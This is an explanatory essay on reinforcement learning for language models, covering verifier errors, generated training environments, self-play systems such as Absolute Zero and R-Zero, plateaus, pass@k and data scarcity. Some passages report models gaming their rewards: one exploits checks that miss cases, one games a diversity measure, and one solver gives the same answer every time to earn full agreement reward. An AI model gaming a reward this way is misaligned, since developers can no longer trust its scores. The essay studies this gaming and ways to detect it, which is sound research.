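Li and colleagues' experiments with judge models suggested that random errors do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose a verifier gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whatever the answer. A correct answer then earns a reward with probability 1 − e and a wrong one with probability e, so the difference in average reward shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. For a model with success rate p, the expected update in the simple example with one parameter becomes

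$$(1-2e)\,p(1-p)$$

An error rate of 27 percent would leave 46 percent of the usual training signal. The model would learn more slowly but still in the right direction.

A model can learn to exploit a consistent error in how its work is checked. If a check rewards touching a bin, training will favour that action. If the tests for the meetings exercise never include back-to-back meetings, a program that handles them wrongly passes every time, and more attempts won't reveal the mistake.

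One remedy is to use a trusted program wherever possible. Hu and colleagues used a planner to solve their tasks, and a coding task from GitHub comes with a fix that people have already accepted. Another remedy is to have several models inspect the task. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, one agent builds a coding environment, tests it and removes traces of the solution. Several others attempt the task, and another examines their work for factual errors, mismatches between the instructions and tests, and ways to cheat. *IQuest-Q1* describes a similar process that repairs faulty tasks and rejects weak tests.

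These inspections should catch many errors, but models with similar training may overlook the same errors. Liu and colleagues check that every environment runs, and for tool-use tasks they also have a model check that the tools can satisfy every request. Their main ablations keep these checks, so they don't measure how much the checks improve training.

### Repeated templates

A model asked for random environments tends to repeat itself. Hu and colleagues therefore gave their generator a different piece of text each time. A question about peanut butter powder, for example, led to an environment in which a nutritionist writes a recipe book.

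Liu and colleagues found that their designer produced the equivalent of 68 distinct environments per hundred when given such texts to read, and four when it had none. Without the texts, it also wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row late in the run, and the average score on the eight tests fell from 58.3 to 53.5. In 2026, Ivison found that directly rewarding a generator for diversity led it to exploit the diversity measure, while outside documents kept the tasks varied for the longest time.

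But variety isn't enough by itself. A version with the documents but without earlier games or a trained designer produced games as varied as the full system's, and it left the model worse than before training. The range of skills also matters. When the team cut the number of skills the games were meant to teach from six to two, the average score reached only 53.7.

### Getting the difficulty right

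A model learns nothing from environments it always passes or always fails, however varied they are. Zeng and colleagues compared puzzles of adjustable difficulty with puzzles limited to a fixed range. A model given only the easiest levels soon solved everything and stopped learning, while most problems in a range from 0 to 100 were unsuitable for it. Choosing a good fixed range is also impractical for many environments at once, since after 400 steps the models had reached anywhere from level 0 to level 12, depending on the puzzle. Using levels 0 to 20 for every puzzle gave consistently worse results than adjusting each puzzle's difficulty separately.

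Newly written environments have no numbered levels, so Liu and colleagues needed another way to judge difficulty. Their designer writes a hint for each game, and the model plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. If r<sub>hint</sub> and r are the average rewards, the designer's estimate of regret is

$$\text{regret} = r_{\text{hint}} - r$$

This method adapts PAIRED by replacing the second agent with a hint, so games that are impossible or already mastered still score zero. In one game about audio settings, the hint raised the average reward from 0.30 to 0.65, which suggests that the model could learn to do better without the hint.

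A hint can also raise the score by giving away an arbitrary secret. The designer's instructions forbid revealing the exact answer, but one published hint comes close. Regret has only 40 percent of the weight in the designer's reward, and the other 60 percent favours games that the model wins 40 to 60 percent of the time.

This combination raised the average score to 58.3, compared with 55.9 for a measure that needs less computation and is based on recent success rates. The designer also became better at hiding solutions: the share of physics games that began by stating the formula fell from 25 to 5 percent. Even late in training, games that the model won between 20 and 80 percent of the time filled only about a third of the available places, so most of the computation for generating and testing games still went into ones that were too easy, too hard or invalid.

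### A generator that knows too little

A model can write problems beyond its own ability because many problems are easier to set than to solve. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an integral. A program picks a function f, works out its derivative f′ by fixed rules, and gives f′ to the learner, which must recover f. The function can be as complicated as needed, since the program never has to solve the integral. A program can also make a Sudoku by filling in a valid grid and hiding some of the numbers. The team found that models struggled to invent problems of this kind, which is one reason the team wrote the puzzles by hand.

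A more knowledgeable model doesn't necessarily write better training environments. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a smaller model's average score rose to 58.3 with games that it kept adapting to its own progress, but only to 53.0 with a fixed set written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the GPT-5.5 version also lacked earlier games as examples, but it suggests that adapting games to the learner can matter more than the strength of the model that writes them.

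Neither method supplies facts that the generator lacks, such as the prices at a real office building. Developers provide some of these facts by giving their generators documents, software and work scenarios, so the supply of environments still depends partly on what people record. The resulting simulations may still not be close enough to real work.

The generator's programming ability also limits how complex an environment it can write. Liu and colleagues therefore expect larger models to produce more useful environments. In their experiments, the average gain was 5.2 points for a model with 4 billion parameters, 5.7 for one with 8 billion, and 8.1 for one with 30 billion. That fits the prediction, but larger models may also learn more from the same environments.

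## Can a model keep improving on tasks it sets itself?

Most of the generators described so far start from documents, existing software or other material that people wrote. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model makes up small programming problems without such material and learns by solving them, while a Python interpreter checks both the problems and the answers.

### One model in two roles

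Every problem consists of a program, an input and the program's output for that input. The solver sees part of this and must supply the rest. In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input. In abduction, it looks for an input that makes the program give a stated output. In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write a program that also works on examples it hasn't seen.

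Training repeats four steps.

1. The model acts as the proposer. It reads a few earlier problems and writes a program and an input that differ from them. (For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.)
2. The interpreter runs the program twice. The system discards the problem if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise it stores the output with the problem.
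3. The same model acts as the solver and tries the problem several times, and the interpreter checks each answer.
4. The model earns one reward for proposing and another for solving. Both rewards update the same parameters.

The only problem the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

In one problem the model wrote, a program adds up a list of numbers one at a time and records each running total. It then looks for a later total that exceeds an earlier one by a target value, and returns the earlier one. The solver is given the program and the output 1, and has to find a list and a target that produce it. It first tries the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, but the totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After three more failures it tries 2, −1, 1 with the same target. The totals are now 2, 1 and 2, and the third is one more than the second, so the program returns the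 second, which is 1. The proposer had used a different input, but any input that gives the right output counts.

If r̄ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues say that this favours problems of moderate difficulty. The formula actually pays most for problems that the solver almost never gets right. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875 and four successes earn it 0.5. However, a very hard problem will often produce no successes and earn nothing. If the solver's true success rate is p and it makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

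$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts per problem, the proposer's expected reward peaks when the solver's success rate is about 26 percent. The solver's training signal is strongest at 50 percent, so the proposer does best with problems somewhat harder than those the solver learns most from.

### What the model gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems, all written by people. Each pair of numbers shows the average scores before and after training.

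| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

Self-written problems were nearly as good as human-written ones when both methods started from the same model. The ordinary Qwen2.5 7B reached 46.8 when trained on its own problems, while the best comparable model trained from it on human-written problems scored 48.6. Llama gained 3.2 points from its own problems and 4.5 from human-written ones. The 7B Coder model scored 50.4 after training on its own problems, but it did not start from the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B.

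The gains in mathematics scores probably overstate how much mathematics the models learned. The 14B Coder model started with a lower score than the 7B one, although a larger model of the same family is unlikely to be worse at mathematics. Part of the 14B model's 22.8-point gain presumably came from learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

Training the proposer added only 1.4 points to the ordinary 7B model's score. The score fell by 3.0 points when the proposer was not shown its earlier problems, and by 3.5 when the tasks were limited to deduction. Variety therefore seems to have mattered more than finely adjusted difficulty.

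The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this last stage of training. All the starting models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, and the 7B model with extra training on code gained 10.2 points, while the ordinary one gained 7.0. People also wrote the interpreter and chose the three types of problem.

### When a vote replaces the interpreter

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) relies on the model's own answers. It starts with two copies of the same model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger writes mathematics questions and gets a higher reward for those at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct.

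Suppose the answer to a counting question is 24. Three of the Solver's eight attempts get this answer, but the other five miss the same case and get 18. The majority vote then rewards 18, and training makes the mistake more common. An interpreter that counted the cases would have rewarded the three correct attempts.

The project's *R-Zero* web page gives scores for three rounds of training. The overall average combines mathematics with three tests of general reasoning.

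| Stage | 4B model, mathematics | 4B model, overall | 8B model, mathematics | 8B model, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 27.1 | 49.2 | 34.5 |
| Questions from an untrained Challenger | 44.4 | 30.8 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 34.3 | 53.4 | 37.9 |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 34.6 | 54.7 | 38.7 |

The first round brought 95 percent of the smaller model's final overall gain and 81 percent of the larger one's. An untrained Challenger was enough for about half of each gain. Meanwhile, the votes' accuracy, judged against a strong outside model, fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. By then, more than a third of the answers the Solver learned from were wrong.

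*SPIRAL* (2025) avoids the vote by having language models play multi-turn zero-sum games against themselves. As in Go, the rules determine the winner, so a shared mistake can't be counted as a correct answer. The method helps with mathematics or programming only if the habits that win games carry over to those tasks.

### Why the gains level off

Later experiments ran for more rounds, and scores eventually fell. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a model that set its own mathematics questions without guidance peaked at 69.5 percent in the third round and fell to 68.0 by the seventh. The accuracy of its votes fell from 83 percent after the first round to 65 percent after the fifth. The paper's method records why the model makes mistakes and aims new questions at those causes. It raised the peak to 72.3 percent and delayed it to the fifth round, but the score had fallen to 71.4 by the seventh.

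Some methods can improve a model only up to a limit. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses a kind of self-play in which the model learns to make its answers resemble those in a fixed dataset. Once its answers do, the model has nothing left to learn from the dataset. In a test with six rounds, scores stopped improving after the third.

In *Survive or Collapse*, the most informative study of these failures, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write Python programs and predict their outputs, much as in Absolute Zero. In some runs they rewarded the solver for matching the interpreter's output, and in others for agreeing with its own other answers. They also switched off the filter that admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. To rule out quirks of Python, they repeated the experiments in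 a small language with 15 operations, where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number.

| What earned the solver a reward | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Tiny language, filter on | Tiny language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the interpreter | 71% | under 1% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Agreeing with its other answers | 67% | under 1% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

Before training, the model scored 14 percent in Python and about 53 percent in the tiny language.

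Voting worked nearly as well as the interpreter when the filter was on. Without the filter, both kinds of reward failed in Python, for different reasons. The interpreter reward failed because the proposer began writing programs whose output changed from run to run, which left no stable answer to compare with. A solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong, which earned the full reward. The voting failure also occurred in the tiny language, so programs with changing output can't be its only cause.

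R-Zero's questions are in ordinary language, and no interpreter can filter out the ambiguous ones. That may be part of why its votes deteriorate.

Pu and colleagues then let through some of the programs the filter would have rejected. With 5 percent let through, test accuracy hardly changed, but on the training problems the solver's agreement with itself was already diverging from its accuracy. As the share rose from 20 to 40 percent, test accuracy fell from 65.1 percent to 0.4 percent. Errors can do more harm here than with a fixed set of tasks, because bad tasks also influence what the proposer writes next.

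Even the runs with a strict filter stopped improving. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still producing new problems. It then learned more slowly from stored problems until step 440, after which it stagnated. By the end, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's problems qualified for training, mainly because so few were of suitable difficulty. Relaxing the filter made things worse. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks. They tested one small model on simple programs, so training with a more capable proposer might keep producing gains for longer.

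Other remedies try to fix the vote or the variety of questions. *CoVerRL* trains the same model to verify answers and filter out those that are popular but wrong. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes the problem to questions that only appear varied. Generators avoid repeats within one batch but return to old questions in later rounds, and many questions that look different need the same skill (as merging meetings and merging hotel bookings do). *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human examples and reports a score 3.0 points above R-Zero's for an 8-billion-parameter model. That gain, which came from outside the loop, is larger than any R-Zero achieved after its first round.

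### Pass@k and the question of new ability

Higher scores don't necessarily mean that a model can do something new. It may only succeed more often at what it could already do. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model's chance of solving problem i is p<sub>i</sub> and there are M problems,

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1-(1-p_i)^k\big)$$

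For example, a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) might solve the meetings exercise in 10 percent of attempts and a harder exercise about booking rooms in 2 percent. After training, it might solve the meetings exercise in 90 percent of attempts but never solve the room-booking one.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 32 | 72% | 50% |
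| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it gets enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. Zhao co-wrote the paper, which appeared a month before Absolute Zero. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other researchers had trained on mathematics problems. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. As training went on, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. Tests on programming and on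 questions about images gave similar results.

With so many attempts, a model might hit the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one attempt with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, a very small sample. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where an answer has to pass tests.

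"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but may narrow the range of problems it can solve. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did widen that range, since those solutions can contain methods the model lacked.

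Absolute Zero reports scores based on one answer per problem, so these scores can't show whether the model learned new methods or became better at choosing among old ones.

### Longer training

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) disagree that the base model sets the limit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a wide mix of reasoning tasks, with measures to stop it from settling too early on a few kinds of answer. They report that trained models stayed ahead of the base model over a wide range of k, the number of attempts per problem, and solved some problems on which the base model failed every time. These failures don't prove that the base model could never find a solution, since after 256 failures in a row, for example, its true success rate could still be around 1 percent. But a method that a model almost never finds is of little use, so making it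 reliable is a real improvement.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report on the same kind of prolonged training, found gains of 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 percent in coding and 54.8 percent in logic puzzles. The starting model had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and had presumably seen much more mathematics than puzzles. Reinforcement learning may therefore add most where earlier training covered least. A later version of ProRL's model had already stopped improving when Zeng and colleagues gave it 400 new puzzle environments, so longer training also runs into limits if the tasks stay the same.

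*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports parts of both positions. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved 23.5 percent of them with one attempt per problem and all 29 with 64 attempts. In another run, scores seemed to level off, but 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, even when the scoring ignored answer format.

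*Select and Improve* (2026) used artificial problems so that the researchers knew exactly what each model had been taught. One model could reason only forward, another only backward, and a third used either method at random. Each method suited one of two kinds of problem. Reinforcement learning taught the third model to pick the right method for each problem. The other two never learned the method they lacked, and levelled off at about 60 and 50 percent. But they did learn to apply their own method to problems of six to nine steps, after earlier practice on problems of two to five.

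That last result suggests a weakness in how people frame the dispute, because on long tasks more reliability can amount to new ability. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake about once in 38,000 attempts, so its pass@256 would be under 1 percent. At 99 percent reliability per step, it would succeed 37 percent of the time on a single attempt. Measured by pass@k, this would be a large gain in ability, even though the model could already do every step. Yue and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from problems with fairly short solutions, where this effect is weaker.

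Problems that the model never solves remain an obstacle. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes ordering the training problems into a curriculum to get past the base model's limits. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) shows the model a reference solution, has it write its own solution with that help, and trains it to produce that solution without the reference. The second method requires someone to supply the reference solution, which a model working only on problems it sets itself wouldn't have.

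### Ceilings on a fixed set of problems

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how far such training can go. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour) and found that a model's success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the starting success rate, C the computation used and A the ceiling. C<sub>mid</sub> is the computation at which the model has achieved half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30 percent with a ceiling of 60 percent, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe. It reaches 45 percent after 2,000 hours, 54 percent after 4,000 and 58 percent after 8,000. Another 8,000 hours add just over one point.

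Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

The ceiling depends on the recipe and the model. For one recipe, computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Longer answers, larger batches and dropping problems the model had mastered also raised it. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. So an early plateau may reflect a poor recipe rather than the limit of what the model could learn.

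More importantly, each curve applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. The main runs repeatedly used the same 53,000 or so mathematics problems, and the test used 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. The curves are good evidence that learning from a fixed set of tasks levels off, but they don't show what would happen if new kinds of task kept arriving.

### Ord's case that the method scales poorly

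The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning takes too much computation to drive much further progress. He began with a chart that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model use 100 times as much computation to answer AIME questions raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much training. A chart for the next model, o3, fits this estimate, showing that its score rose from 26 to 88 percent as training increased 10,000-fold.

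Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much pretraining computation. By earlier estimates, a model would need about 1,000 times as much computation per answer to get the same benefit. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, six instead of three, so the same benefit would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning computation.

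The early gains were cheap because developers started with so little of this training. If it grows from 1 to 10 percent of the cost of pretraining, the total cost rises by only 9 percent. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 and that other developers were close to it. He expected later gains to come mainly from letting models think for longer, which raises the cost of each use.

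The argument about costs is convincing, but the millionfold figure is much less certain. It combines rough conversion rates with slopes from a few charts, mostly of one mathematics competition. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axis of one of these, the o1 chart. The figure also holds only if the training method stays the same. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, better training methods reached higher scores with the same computation, and a larger model learned more from each hour.

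Their curves also have a different shape from the one Ord describes. With B = 2, a model goes from a fifth to four fifths of its possible gain with four times as much computation, and then nearly stops improving. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models and tests differ. But if OpenAI's slow, steady gains came partly from adding new tasks, further progress would depend on the supply of good tasks as well as on computation. One of Khatri and colleagues' findings does support Ord. Allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but raised the performance ceiling, so part of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on longer thinking.

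### How long the runs were

The longest of these experiments used problems that already existed.

| Study | Source of the tasks | Longest run | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The model | More than 200 steps | Short Python problems |
| Huang and colleagues | The model | 3 rounds | Mathematics questions |
| *Learning What to Practice* | The model | 7 rounds | Mathematics questions |
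| Pu and colleagues | The model | Up to 700 steps | Predicting what programs print |
| Liu, Diao and colleagues | Existing problems | About 2,000 steps, 16,000 GPU-hours | Mixed reasoning tasks |
| Khatri and colleagues | Existing problems | 7,400 steps, 100,000 GPU-hours | Mathematics, with code in a separate run |

Researchers have extended self-set tasks to other areas. *Agent0* adds tools, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one copy of a model writes code that draws a picture, and another answers questions about it. *LongZero* (2026) applies the idea to long documents. Nearly all the tasks in these systems still have short answers that a program or a vote can check. None of the experiments with self-set tasks in the table used a model with more than 14 billion parameters or came near Khatri and colleagues' 100,000 GPU-hours. The plateaus are therefore well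 documented for small models over short runs, but no public experiment has tested how long a leading developer's model could keep finding useful tasks for itself.

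## Has the shortage of data slowed progress, and is it expected to?

Researchers have predicted that a shortage of data would slow the improvement of the leading models. Those models' public benchmark results are one way to test the predictions.

### Two predictions

Ilya Sutskever made the best-known prediction. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall*, an essay written the next day, treated this as important news because Sutskever was perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling. A month later, Sutskever told NeurIPS that pretraining in its present form would "unquestionably end", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. In the transcript *Pre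 training Is Dead* he compares data to a fossil fuel and says that "we've achieved peak data, and there will be no more". The Decoder noted that data, unlike oil, can be copied, and took his concern to be the limited knowledge that models can extract from it.

Sutskever was predicting the end of a method. He expected progress to continue by other means, and suggested agents and synthetic data.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, from about May 2025, gives a more detailed forecast that combines limits on computation and text. It estimates that the largest training systems become about 3.55 times as powerful each year, because developers spend more than twice as much and each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation. A system would cost $22–28 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The author doubts that anyone will pay $770 billion unless AI has become a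 transformative commercial success. Once spending stops growing, computing power would increase only about 1.4-fold a year, as computation gets cheaper. It would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

The forecast for text is gloomier than Villalobos and colleagues' because it allows for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. These models need less computation but more data. The post cites measurements in which a model that uses 1 in 32 of its parameters at a time needed about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. If ordinary models need 40, the ratio ρ becomes 240. The best dataset for a budget of C operations is then

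$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{\rho\, C}{6}}$$

A training run of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which the author thought possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens. A run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> in 2028 would need 1,400 trillion, 3.5 times what the Chinchilla ratio gives. Five passes over Qwen3's dataset would supply only 180 trillion. The author also suspected that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, and expected this question to be largely resolved by 2028.

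Several readers disputed the timing. One expected no visible slowdown until 2031 or 2032, because developers take a few years to fully use their computing power. Another estimated that computing power would later grow 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. A third doubted that repeating a huge dataset helps much, because twenty explanations of the same equation are already repeats in a sense. Someone replied that more text still helps with rare facts, which may appear only once in a hundred billion tokens.

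### The record through 2026

The broadest measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, it combines at least four benchmark scores for each model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between models matters. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new models. The first four scores below come from Epoch AI's table of leading reasoning models, and the last from its page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

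| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. In an earlier analysis, it put the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. So the index shows no slowdown after Sutskever's talk, and if anything, progress had sped up a few months before it.

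ARC-AGI-3 is a narrower test, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games. When the ARC Prize foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. In September, Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This is the like-for-like figure because it comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry notes forward.

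The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that Astra scored much higher, 99.9 percent, with a different harness that ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress old material. That gain required no new training data, so the benchmark partly measures how well the surrounding software handles memory. Even the rise on the Standard harness doesn't show that models have learned to handle anything unfamiliar, because developers may have trained them on similar games.

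Results from the last months of 2026 are harder to place on a trend. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on another composite measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But that score may not be comparable with scores from earlier in the year, because the index's new version re-scored only the newest models. Globaia stopped using the index in November for that reason.

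The forum forecast is still untested because the slowdown it predicts begins after 2028. Its assumption about money has gained some support. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027* cites a Brookings paper projecting that capital spending by five large technology companies will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026. A Wells Fargo analyst says most investors expect AI spending to slow meaningfully in 2028. Other analysts quoted there think rising costs are unlikely to derail construction while financing remains available. None of this evidence concerns data, so if progress slows around 2028, it will be hard to tell how much a shortage of text contributed.

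### Why progress doesn't show that data was plentiful

Developers kept making progress partly by changing where their data came from. Epoch AI says the faster growth in its index roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and with more reinforcement learning. It compares the 14 points a year with 6 for models without reasoning training. Reinforcement learning gets much of its data from a model's own attempts at tasks, so it can speed up progress even while good text runs short. Sutskever could therefore be right about pretraining even though the index kept rising.

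To measure how much the shortage slowed progress, we would have to compare the actual record with a world that had, say, ten times as much good text. Forethought thinks progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet data, and that new techniques like reinforcement learning made up for this. That seems likely, but Forethought doesn't estimate how much slower progress was.

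Languages with less text offer a partial comparison. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content and that China plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If Chinese made up the same share of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens, it would amount to about 4 trillion tokens, a ninth of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Alibaba must have made up the difference with other languages, repetition or synthetic text.

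Russian developers also train their models on text in other languages. Researchers at ITMO, a university in St Petersburg, estimate that the Russian-language web is 10 to 20 times smaller than the worldwide one, according to Inc. Russia. They think 5 to 30 percent of a multilingual model's training data needs to be in Russian. Russian models held the top six places in early 2026 on a test of 14,000 questions about Russia, but the results are little evidence of their ability in programming or mathematics. A model can apparently learn general skills from English text more easily than local facts. Scientific, medical and engineering material is scarcest, and more ordinary web text would not fix that. Since every developer can use English text, progress in these countries doesn't show what would happen if the whole world had less text.

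### Better data or better learning?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that recent models improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He sees little evidence that models have become better at learning from a given amount. He counts reinforcement learning as a way of making data, since developers use computation to find attempts that a verifier accepts and then train the model to reproduce them. This works only if the model already has some chance of finding a correct solution, so developers also buy demonstrations from experts in each skill. Patel points to job listings for people who turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings.

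His main evidence is Epoch AI's finding that open models lag only about four months behind the best closed ones. He says competitors can train on a leading model's answers but can't see its architecture or training tricks, so they would take longer to catch up if those were driving progress.

This inference is weak, because copying a model's answers transfers some of its abilities however the model got them. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Von Werra gives the example of DeepSeek, which used a complex reinforcement learning process to teach R1 to reason. Small models then learned the same behaviour by imitating R1's written solutions. The small models needed only data, but DeepSeek needed a training method to produce it. Patel's claim is also hard to test because he defines data so broadly that a better reinforcement learning algorithm would count as a better source of data.

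Measurements of efficiency don't settle the question either. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Better learning could explain this, but Forethought considers it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large part of such gains. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the improvement to data.

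*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes experiments to isolate the role of data. For instance, researchers could train models with 2022 and 2026 training recipes, each on 2022 and 2026 data, using the same amount of computation in all four cases. The results would show whether the recipe or the data made more difference. Kim and colleagues' results with small models suggest that a better recipe can reduce the need for data severalfold, but leading developers don't disclose whether they use such recipes.

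Von Werra's essay also links models' skills to the data available for training. Early language models were good at tasks with many examples on the web, like recipes and news summaries, and poor at programming and mathematics. They improved at programming when developers made better use of GitHub, which keeps finished code along with earlier versions, discussions and proposed changes. For Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba gathered up to a trillion tokens of mathematics, some of it synthetic. Science remains harder because papers report results but rarely include the failed experiments and discussions that led to them.

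Programming and mathematics are also the fields where a program can most easily check an answer, so it is hard to know whether the amount of data or the checking mattered more. Games help to separate the two. Reed says that Claude writes convincing advice about the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well, although the web has plenty of strategy guides. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games that have few guides but are scored automatically, and scores rose very quickly. These examples suggest that a large amount of writing about a subject isn't enough, but they are compatible with a narrower version of von Werra's claim, that models need records of people or programs doing the task.

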